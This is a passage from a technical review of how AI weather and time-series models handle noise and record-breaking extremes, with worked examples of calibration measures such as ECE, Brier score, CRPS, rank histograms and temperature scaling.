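Rathkopf argues that scientists can keep such errors under control, and uses GenCast as an example. GenCast learns from ERA5, which is already consistent with physical laws, and differences between its runs can reveal doubtful details. He also says that GenCast's training penalises violations of physical laws, but he supports this with a 2021 review that predates the model.

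His argument is strongest for details that vary from run to run, such as the position of a shower. If every run shares an error, their agreement makes the error look reliable. A meaningless starting state is a different problem, because the physical quality of ERA5 does not help a model that never receives a real atmosphere. Checking the input is the way to anticipate the error when FourCastNetv2 starts from random numbers.

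### General forecasting models and noise

The same question applies to time-series foundation models, which forecast any sequence of numbers, from electricity demand to sales. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that developers train such a model once on a large, varied collection of series. The model then forecasts a new series from that series' history, without further training.

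Pure noise is a useful test because the best possible forecast is known. If each value is independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best single forecast is always 0, and its average squared error is 1. A model that continues the series with fluctuations that resemble the data has an average squared error of 2, because the variance of its forecasts adds to the variance of the data.

Artificial series also avoid the risk that a model was trained on its test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports that only about 6% of the 401 benchmark datasets used to evaluate 22 of these models were absent from all the models' training data. The study therefore generated its own series and compared five foundation models with classical methods. Only Google's TimesFM-3 had a limit on how badly it did in the worst case, and only for monthly forecasts up to two years ahead. A model that does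 well on average can therefore still fail badly on particular kinds of series.

*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series* (2025) comes closer to a test on noise. It measures models' errors on repeating waves at different signal-to-noise ratios. Because a repeating pattern is always present, the results concern how well models find a weak signal and are only indirect evidence of what they do when there is none.

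If a thermometer sticks at 20°C, its readings contain no information about tomorrow's temperature, but the natural continuation of this constant series is 20°C with almost no uncertainty. That forecast would get a perfect score on a benchmark that used later readings from the same broken thermometer.

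## What weather models forecast when the event exceeds their training record

A weather model can also fail in the opposite way, by forecasting ordinary weather when its input contains clear evidence of an extreme. The high pressure, dry soil and warm air that cause a record heatwave are often in place a few days before it. Given these conditions, a physics-based model may forecast 42°C, while a learned model forecasts 39°C because its training data for that place contain nothing above 40°C. The lower forecast looks as definite as any other, so someone relying on it would see no reason to prepare for a record.

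Researchers call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example of it.

### Why learned forecasts flatten extremes

Some statistical methods can't forecast values outside the range of their training data. A random forest, for example, averages the outcomes of past cases that resemble the new one, and an average is never higher than the highest value in it. *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes* (2022) warns that random forests may therefore be a poor choice when forecasts beyond the record matter.

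A neural network has no such strict limit, but its training loss measures only errors on outcomes that occurred. Two networks that fit the past equally well have the same loss, even if one would forecast 45°C for an unprecedented pattern and the other 39°C. Training with squared error tends to produce the lower value, because the error is minimised by averaging over similar patterns, most of which led to milder weather.

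A physics-based model computes the next state from equations that hold for weak and strong weather alike. Above the friction layer near the ground, for example, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, where g is gravity and Z is the height of a given pressure surface at distance r from the centre. V is the wind speed, and f is the effect of the Earth's rotation at the storm's latitude. If the wind is 40 metres per second at 50 km from the centre, at 20° latitude, and the pressure force triples, the balanced wind rises to 70 metres per second. This calculation doesn't require data from a past storm of that strength.

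Physics-based models can forecast values outside the range of past data, but they have other weaknesses. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They point to the models' limited resolution and simplified formulas for processes such as convection, and note that these formulas may work less well in extreme conditions.

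### Training without the strongest cyclones

The most direct test is to delete the extremes from a model's training data and see whether it can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an earlier model than the one that Lizerbram and colleagues started from random numbers. They prepared five versions of its training data, which covered 1979 to 2015:

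- all the data;
- the data without any state in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5;
- the data without an equal number of randomly chosen states, but with every strong cyclone kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

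They trained five networks on each version from different random starting weights, for 25 in total. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from networks whose training data included strong storms predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. All the forecasts from networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. These networks forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one.

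The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When the forecasts began before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks without strong storms in their training data had some skill for about a day, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become unstable and were about to break down.

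Without the deleted storms in their training data, the networks still forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones about as well as networks trained on all the data, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. Sun and colleagues stress that the forecasts gave no sign of being wrong. Each storm had 255 forecasts, from five networks and 51 starting states. For Lee, all 255 were too weak, so their agreement would have been misleading.

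The experiment's design may understate how well a network can extrapolate. FourCastNet's training also uses the two states that follow each example, so the researchers had to delete the two states before any that fell below 988 hPa. Every storm left in the data at 990 hPa therefore stayed at or above 988 hPa for the next 12 hours. A network trained on this data would learn, correctly for these storms, that strengthening stops near that threshold. A real historical record still includes the storms that went on to strengthen, so a network trained on it might extrapolate somewhat better.

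The experiment also covers only one model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation.

### Events that are new to a place

An event can break every local record and still resemble something in a model's training data. Sun and colleagues found that networks trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast strengthening for every test storm there, often with pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, these networks did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Networks trained without strong Atlantic storms also did much better in the Atlantic than those trained without strong storms anywhere.

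Training on other storms helps a network forecast an unfamiliar one only if the storms are physically similar. The training data contained many winter storms from outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the networks forecast tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat released by condensing water vapour, and its strongest winds are close to the centre. Winter storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their pressure is less closely tied to their winds.

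Models may also forecast some record events well because they have learned from similar extremes in other places. GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 may be an example.

*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models in cooler and warmer climates, and the same explanation may apply to its results. The models kept much of their skill, perhaps because most of the temperatures that are new to a place in a warmer climate already occur elsewhere on Earth. Their bias towards the climate of their training data is a mild form of flattening. These tests cover whole climates, so they are weak evidence about the most violent storms within them.

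### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared how GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Fuxi and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, forecast record weather over all land outside Antarctica. They counted a value in ERA5 as a record if it went beyond every value in the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017.

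The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one temperature reading in 1,100 was a heat record. The number of separate events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break the record in hundreds of neighbouring cells at once.

Over all days, most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES, but HRES had smaller errors than all three on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast range. Its lead was largest in the first few days and narrowed after five days. The AI models also predicted fewer records than occurred. The results were similar for 2018, and for the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather used in daily forecasting.

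The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on their forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES's error was almost constant for cold records, and HRES underestimated heat and wind records by far less than the AI models did.

A forecast's shortfall can grow in a straight line even without a cap. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and a flawless forecast of the average explains 95% of their variation. On days that turn out 10°C above normal, this forecast will be 0.5°C too low on average, because some of the heat was unpredictable. Each further degree adds 0.05°C to the shortfall, whereas a hard cap would add a full degree. The evidence for a cap is therefore the steepness of the line and the contrast with HRES, which forecast the same unpredictable weather.

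### How scoring changes the ranking

Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken favours a model that forecasts too many records, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the record is 40°C, and the evidence supports a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 36°C. A forecaster who always says 42°C is perfect on the record days and wrong on all the others.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mistake for 2022 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* The first author of the record study also co-wrote this paper. In the table, "missed" is the share of actual records that a model did not forecast, and "false" is the share of its forecast records that did not happen. The figures combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

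| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, but about two-thirds of the heat records it forecast never happened. Aurora missed far more heat records, but about 71% of the ones it forecast did happen. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records. When they used a score that also penalises false alarms, and does so more heavily than misses, Aurora generally came first and HRES did much worse at longer ranges.

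Part of the difference arises because the AI models in this comparison forecast a central value, such as the average, while HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather. In the example, the average is 37.8°C, so a forecast of the average never predicts a record. A forecast drawn at random from the two outcomes correctly predicts 30% of the records.

This explains why HRES misses fewer records, but not why its squared error on them is lower. On days that reach 42°C, the constant forecast of 37.8°C has a squared error of 17.6, while the random draw averages 25.2, so HRES must have some other advantage. For heat, one advantage may be that it exaggerates, since it forecast 52% more heat records than occurred. For cold and wind, it forecast about the right number of records, so its lower error is some evidence that the AI models understate extremes even when judged as forecasts of the average.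 Biegert and colleagues note that their reference data, which come from ECMWF's own analysis, slightly favour HRES.

They also converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, much as Nath and colleagues did for rainfall over Africa. After this conversion, HRES no longer led consistently. The models' forecasts were roughly equally informative about records, though Pangu-Weather's were slightly less so. In an earlier comparison of this type, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast range.

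A forecaster who knew that a model underpredicts records could therefore treat a forecast just below the record as a warning. But Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same year of data they scored, so the score measures what a model could achieve with a perfect correction. For an unprecedented event, there are no earlier cases from which to learn the correction.

### Probabilistic models and storm tracks

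Models that forecast a range of outcomes avoid much of the averaging problem. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared versions of GenCast and FGN (under the name WeatherNext 2) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record temperatures exceeded every run of the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for FGN and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

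A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of misses to between 9% and 16%, so its original misses came partly from errors that simple statistics can fix. Both AI models still beat the corrected ensemble on scores that also count false alarms.

These results depend on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models' advantage was clear against the operational analysis, which had been used to fine-tune them, but inconsistent against ERA5. The AI models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although half of the station records still exceeded every AI run, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

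Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation. A temperature record broken by half a degree is only slightly beyond past data, whereas the deleted cyclones were far outside the training data. The study also covers only temperature in a single year.

Newer models have improved more at forecasting where tropical cyclones go than how strong they get. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN forecast location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast still underestimated the strongest winds, while the bias of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10%. Sun and colleagues point out that the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare, so accurate tracks are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate.

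Messori and colleagues reached a similar overall judgement. In the studies they reviewed, AI models mostly did better on storm tracks and hot or cold extremes, physics-based models tended to do better on storm intensity, and the evidence on heavy rain was mixed. They concluded that physics-based models keep their advantage on record-breaking events, but their formal review left out preprints.

### The February 2026 blizzard

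*AI Got Beat by Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reports that the American physics-based model GFS consistently predicted a major snowstorm in the north-eastern United States, while AI models were less certain. Central Park got nearly 20 inches of snow, but the GFS overstated the threat to parts of the Mid-Atlantic.

Including ECMWF's models changes the comparison. The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026), written by weather forecasters, agrees that the GFS did best. But ECMWF's physics-based model predicted far too little rain and snow, even six hours ahead, and its AI model, AIFS, did somewhat better. AIFS predicted a strong storm on the Tuesday before, stopped predicting it that night, and did not fully return to its earlier forecast until Friday.

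Changes like these are a different failure from the steady, wrong forecasts that networks trained without strong storms made in the cyclone experiment. A forecaster who sees a storm appear, vanish and return has reason to keep watching, unlike one who sees only those networks' forecasts for Hurricane Lee, although the hesitation can delay warnings.

The blizzard was also only partly outside the historical record. Providence, Rhode Island, got 37.9 inches of snow, more than nine inches above its previous record, but Central Park's 2016 record still stands. Because one physics-based model was right and another was wrong, the storm provides little evidence about whether AI models can extrapolate.

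### Withholding famous extremes as a test

Shruti Nath of the University of Oxford and her co-authors have proposed a standard test for AI weather models. Developers would remove an agreed set of "iconic" extreme events, such as the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, from the training data and use them only for testing, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Changing the Way We Predict the Weather*. They call this AI Retraining Without Iconic Events, or AIRWIE. In *More extreme weather is coming* (2026), Nath argues that AI forecasting could be invaluable if experts can address its limitations.

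Other researchers are already testing models on extreme rainfall left out of training. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. Its developers kept 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, out of training, then had it generate 32 versions of each from the storm's first rainfall. Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) presented a framework for such tests in *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*

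The main advantage of AIRWIE is that everyone would know what a model had not been trained on. This is less clear in the record studies, because developers trained or fine-tuned some models on data from after 2017, so a "record" may not exceed everything in a model's training data. The main drawback of AIRWIE is that models would need retraining. Training one FourCastNet network took about a week on four processors, and newer models require more computation.

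If developers removed the Pacific Northwest heatwave from the training data but kept similar heatwaves from other regions, the model could forecast it well by learning from those, as it did between the ocean basins. This would be useful, but it would not show that the model can go beyond everything in its data. The test would also need days that looked threatening but stayed ordinary, since a model that exaggerates every heatwave could otherwise pass.

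If a model failed, developers could add simulated extremes to its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking them from physics-based climate models. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, instead searched for small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona that would make it follow a path like Hurricane Sandy's. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based simulations more promising than storms from generative AI models, which had not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

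## How calibration is measured

Researchers measure calibration by grouping many forecasts by stated probability and comparing them with what happened. They need many because one dry day does not prove that a forecast of an 80% chance of rain was wrong.

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain for each of 100 days. On 50 days the forecast is 80%, and it rains on 30 of them. On the other 50 days the forecast is 20%, and it rains on 10. The 20% forecasts match the observed frequency exactly, but the 80% forecasts are too high because it rained on only 60% of those days.

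### One label or all of them

A classifier f turns an input X into a list of probabilities, one for each label. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call it calibrated if, for every possible list p and every label k,

P(Y = k | f(X) = p) = pₖ

where Y is the correct label. Among all the photographs for which the classifier gives 70% to sheep, 20% to dog and 10% to cat, 70% must show sheep, 20% dogs and 10% cats.

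Researchers can rarely test this, because there are too many possible lists of probabilities. If every probability is a multiple of 10%, three labels allow 66 lists, ten labels allow 92,378, and the 1,000 labels of ImageNet allow about 3 × 10²³. According to *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), there are so many possible lists that grouping similar forecasts cannot give an accurate estimate of the all-label error on ImageNet.

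Most studies therefore test only the top label, the one the classifier outputs. If ŷ is that label and c is its probability, the condition is

P(Y = ŷ | confidence = c) = c

Top-label calibration is a weaker condition. A 20% chance of rain is also an 80% confidence in "dry", so the forecaster in the example is 80% confident in the top label every day and right on 70 of the 100 days. If it had never rained on the days with a 20% forecast, the forecaster would have been right on 80 days, which is perfect top-label calibration. But it would still have rained on only 60% of the days with an 80% forecast, and on none of the days with a 20% forecast.

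### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the rain example, the point at (20%, 20%) lies on the diagonal and the point at (80%, 60%) lies below it. When the diagram plots a classifier's accuracy against its confidence, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

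Real classifiers produce thousands of different confidences, so researchers first sort the predictions into bins, such as 70% to 80% and 80% to 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two quantities, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, conf(m) is the average stated probability in the bin, and acc(m) is the share of correct answers (in the example, the share of wet days). The forecaster's ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.10.

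Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recommend using the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20, when the worst case matters most. They also point out that a reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may affect very few of them.

### Scores that also count information

A forecaster who announces 40% every day has an ECE of zero, because it rains on 40 of the 100 days. But those forecasts are no help in deciding which day to take an umbrella. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the forecast pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day:

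BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. In the example, 70 forecasts are off by 0.2 and 30 are off by 0.8, so the score is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22.

If pₘ is the forecast in group m, oₘ is the observed frequency in that group and ō is the overall frequency, the score splits into three parts:

BS = Σₘ (nₘ/n)(pₘ − oₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ/n)(oₘ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

- Reliability is the squared calibration gap, 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02.
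- Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones. Both groups differ from the overall 40% by 0.2, so it is 0.04. It lowers the score.
- Uncertainty depends only on the weather and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The total is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. The constant 40% forecast has no reliability error and no resolution, so it scores 0.24. The miscalibrated forecaster therefore does better than the perfectly calibrated one. Changing the 80% forecasts to 60% would remove the reliability term and lower the score to 0.20. *V-ECE* (2026) cites a general result of this kind, in which a model's calibration error is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of its best recalibrated version.

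Log loss is the −log p penalty from training, averaged over the test cases. If pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened,

LL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

This gives 0.64 for the forecaster in the example and 0.67 for the constant 40%. Log loss penalizes mistaken certainty more severely than the Brier score does. If the forecaster had said 100% on the days when it said 80%, the Brier score would have risen to 0.28, but the log loss would have been infinite, because 20 of those days were dry.

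Both are proper scoring rules, which means stating the true probability gives the best score on average. If a day has a 60% chance of rain, the expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.28 for a forecast of 80%. Minderer and colleagues note that training with a proper scoring rule is guaranteed to produce a calibrated model only at the minimum of the loss and with unlimited data.

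### Forecasts of an amount

A model that forecasts rainfall in millimetres can give a probability for every possible amount. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares that whole distribution with the amount y that fell:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x mm, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the observed amount y was at most x mm and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier penalty at threshold x, and the CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds. If every wet day in the example brings 6 mm, the penalty is the same at every threshold between 0 and 6 mm. The average CRPS is then 6 × 0.22 = 1.32 mm, compared with 1.44 mm for the constant 40% forecast.

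Like the Brier score, the CRPS reflects both how well calibrated forecasts are and how informative they are, so a good value does not prove good calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from blood glucose measurements, where a common approximation of the CRPS ranked ARIMA, a classical statistical model, as the best calibrated, but a direct measure of calibration did not.

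For ensembles, a rank histogram tests calibration on its own. Each day, forecasters sort the runs from lowest to highest and note where the observed value falls among them. With 50 runs, there are 51 possible positions, and if the real weather behaves like one more run, each position comes up about 2% of the time and the histogram is flat. A U shape means the observed value falls outside the runs too often, usually because the runs agree too closely. A hump in the middle means the runs are too spread out, and a slope means they are consistently too high or too low.

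The histogram has to include ordinary days, because temperatures would fall outside even a perfect ensemble's range more often on days chosen for being extreme. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, record temperatures often exceeded every run of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but that result alone does not show that the ensemble is miscalibrated.

Forecasters also compare the spread of an ensemble, the standard deviation of its runs, with the root-mean-square error of its average. For a large calibrated ensemble, the ratio of spread to error is close to 1. In the rain example, with 6 mm on wet days, the spread is 2.4 mm for both forecasts. The error is also 2.4 mm on the 20% days but 3.2 mm on the 80% days, so the ratio over all 100 days is 0.85. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* suggests that the runs of AI weather models stay too close together, which would also put their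 ratio below 1.

In a stable climate, an ensemble made of weather from randomly chosen past years would have a flat histogram and a ratio of about 1. Like the constant 40% forecast, it would pass both tests without containing any information about the day being forecast.

### Bins, small samples and hidden groups

The ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose it rains on 30 of 50 days with an 80% forecast and on 20 of 50 days with a 20% forecast. The first group of forecasts is 20 points too high and the second is 20 points too low, so the ECE is 0.20 if each group has its own bin. With a single bin, the ECE is zero, because the average forecast is 50% and it rains on 50% of days. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport* in effect used a single bin for its 96 cases, because it compared only a model's average chance of rain with how often it rained.

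Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each contains few predictions. If a forecaster says 60% on five days and the true probability is 60% each day, the observed frequency will still differ by chance from the forecast, by an average of about 0.17. The average gap falls to about 0.06 with 50 days and 0.02 with 500. The ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins add up. *V-ECE* describes the binned estimate as biased and inconsistent, and says it tends to be too high.

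Minderer and colleagues compared many versions of BiT, a convolutional network, after correcting each for general over- or underconfidence. The more accurate versions appeared better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse with others. Chance error in the calibration estimate can cause this reversal because it is largest when a model is right about half the time, so it affects accurate models less.

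A third weakness, which remains even with unlimited data, is that errors in different groups can cancel out in the average. In the original example, the forecaster's 20% forecasts look perfect. But suppose half of them were for days with a sea wind, when it rained 40% of the time, and half were for days with a land wind, when it never rained. The forecasts were then too low for the first group and too high for the second. The pneumonia classifiers that Zech and colleagues studied carry the same risk, because they could look calibrated across all hospitals combined but be miscalibrated at individual ones.

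### Image classifiers since 2017

In 2017, Guo and colleagues drew attention to the overconfidence of neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network from the 1990s had an ECE of 0.049, while a much more accurate 110-layer network had one of 0.165. Two large ImageNet networks had ECEs of 0.063 and 0.055. Most of the models they tested had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" attributes large networks' overconfidence to what happens late in training. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident. For example, raising the probability of a correct label from 99% to 99.9% cuts the log loss on that image from 0.010 to 0.001. On new images, the network also becomes more confident in some of its wrong answers. In one CIFAR-100 run, the log loss on test images got worse late in training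 even as the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalisation (which rescales values inside the network), and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the worse calibration.

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found no continuing trend towards poor calibration. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among the most accurate and best calibrated. More training data did not explain this. When BiT's initial training set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after correction stayed at about 0.018 for one version. The researchers suggest that network design matters more. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy, but in that test it chose from a list of class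 names, so the result does not cover vision-language models that reply in sentences.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newer classifiers ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident on ImageNet, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). The study tested only six ImageNet models, which differ in design, training data and training method, so its results cannot identify the cause. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, contrary to what Minderer and colleagues had found on ordinary photographs.

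### Time-series models

Time-series foundation models usually give quantiles, such as a value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. The probabilistic calibration error is the average gap between each stated percentage, from 10% to 90%, and the share of outcomes that fell below the corresponding value. It ranges from 0 to 0.5.

Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models on six datasets. Their calibration error was mostly close to or below 0.05, and lower than for two older methods. The exception was monthly patent data, on which every method was overconfident. On random noise, the foundation models did well on both accuracy and calibration, which is good evidence that they do not routinely find patterns in noise.

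Adler and colleagues suggest that these models avoid the overconfidence of image classifiers because their training loss takes calibration into account. This cannot be the full explanation, because the −log p loss used for classifiers is also lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

The results were worse for long forecasts that a model builds from its own earlier output, and all the models that worked this way were overconfident. If a model feeds back a single value as though it were a measurement, the next step ignores the uncertainty about that value. Feeding back several possible values helped only partly. With one such method and short steps, the share of outcomes inside the stated intervals was often at least 15 percentage points too low.

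*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and shows how much a single average can hide. The table gives the calibration error for all forecasts pooled, for each step ahead separately, and for each step ahead with high predicted values also separated from low ones.

| Model | All forecasts pooled | Each step ahead | Each step and predicted value |
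|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial-Base | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The pooled errors of TiRex and Chronos-Bolt agree with the values of about 0.05 that Adler and colleagues reported. The additional error appears only when the forecasts are split up. Sampling noise explains part of it, including about half of the increase between the last two columns for TiRex. But pooling can hide large errors where they matter most. When one model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10th percentile, instead of the expected 10%. Even in the pooled figures, Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

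### Calibration outside the training distribution

A forecaster who is well calibrated on one population may not be on another. Suppose the forecaster with the hidden wind groups moves to a season in which every day with a 20% forecast has a sea wind. It now rains on 40% of those days. This is covariate shift, because the chance of rain for each kind of wind has not changed. Only a forecaster who had the right probability for each kind of wind would have stayed calibrated, and the original test could not show whether this one did.

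A change in the base rate has a similar effect. Suppose the forecaster now says 60% instead of 80% and is perfectly calibrated in their home region. They said 60% before 30 of the 40 wet days and 20 of the 60 dry ones, and 20% before the rest. In a region where it rains on only 10% of days, but the same signs precede the same proportion of wet days and the same proportion of dry days as at home, rain will follow 20% of the 60% forecasts and 4% of the 20% forecasts. The ECE rises from zero to 0.25, although the forecaster distinguishes wet days from dry ones as well as before.

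Under semantic shift, no answer can be right, so the ECE on the unfamiliar inputs equals the average confidence. The ECE was therefore 0.84 for the CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of shift. According to Minderer and colleagues, it found that accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift increased, and that methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily help on shifted data. Minderer and colleagues found the same decline on ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other damage added at five levels of severity. The decline was slower for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, and for larger models in most families. The designs with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary photographs also had the best combination on several sets of naturally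 different photographs.

Changing an image's appearance doesn't always worsen calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* varied the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by up to 50% in either direction, and one of its two calibration measures hardly changed for either of two networks.

Hekler and colleagues found that calibration can appear to improve under shift. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the ECE of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of newer, underconfident models fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The researchers explain that shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the underconfidence. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 86% to 76% and its average confidence falls from 77% to 74%, the gap shrinks from nine points to two, even though the model makes more mistakes and its confidence has fallen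 much less than its accuracy. The effect disappeared on damaged images of skin lesions, where the newer models' calibration also got worse as accuracy fell.

Measuring calibration in a new setting requires correct labels from that setting, which are often unavailable. Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy without labels, for example by assuming that accuracy has fallen as much as average confidence has. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differed from the training data. Most methods did well on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies had mainly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people.

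## Methods that correct a model's stated confidence

If a classifier gives 98% confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time, the simplest remedy is to adjust the stated confidence without changing the classifier. Developers can also retrain it to be less confident, combine several models, or replace the single answer with a set of possible answers.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

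pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The logits 4, 1 and 0 for sheep, dog and cat gave probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Dividing them by T = 2 gives logits of 2, 0.5 and 0, and probabilities of 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. "Sheep" is still the top label, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, the method therefore can't reduce accuracy.

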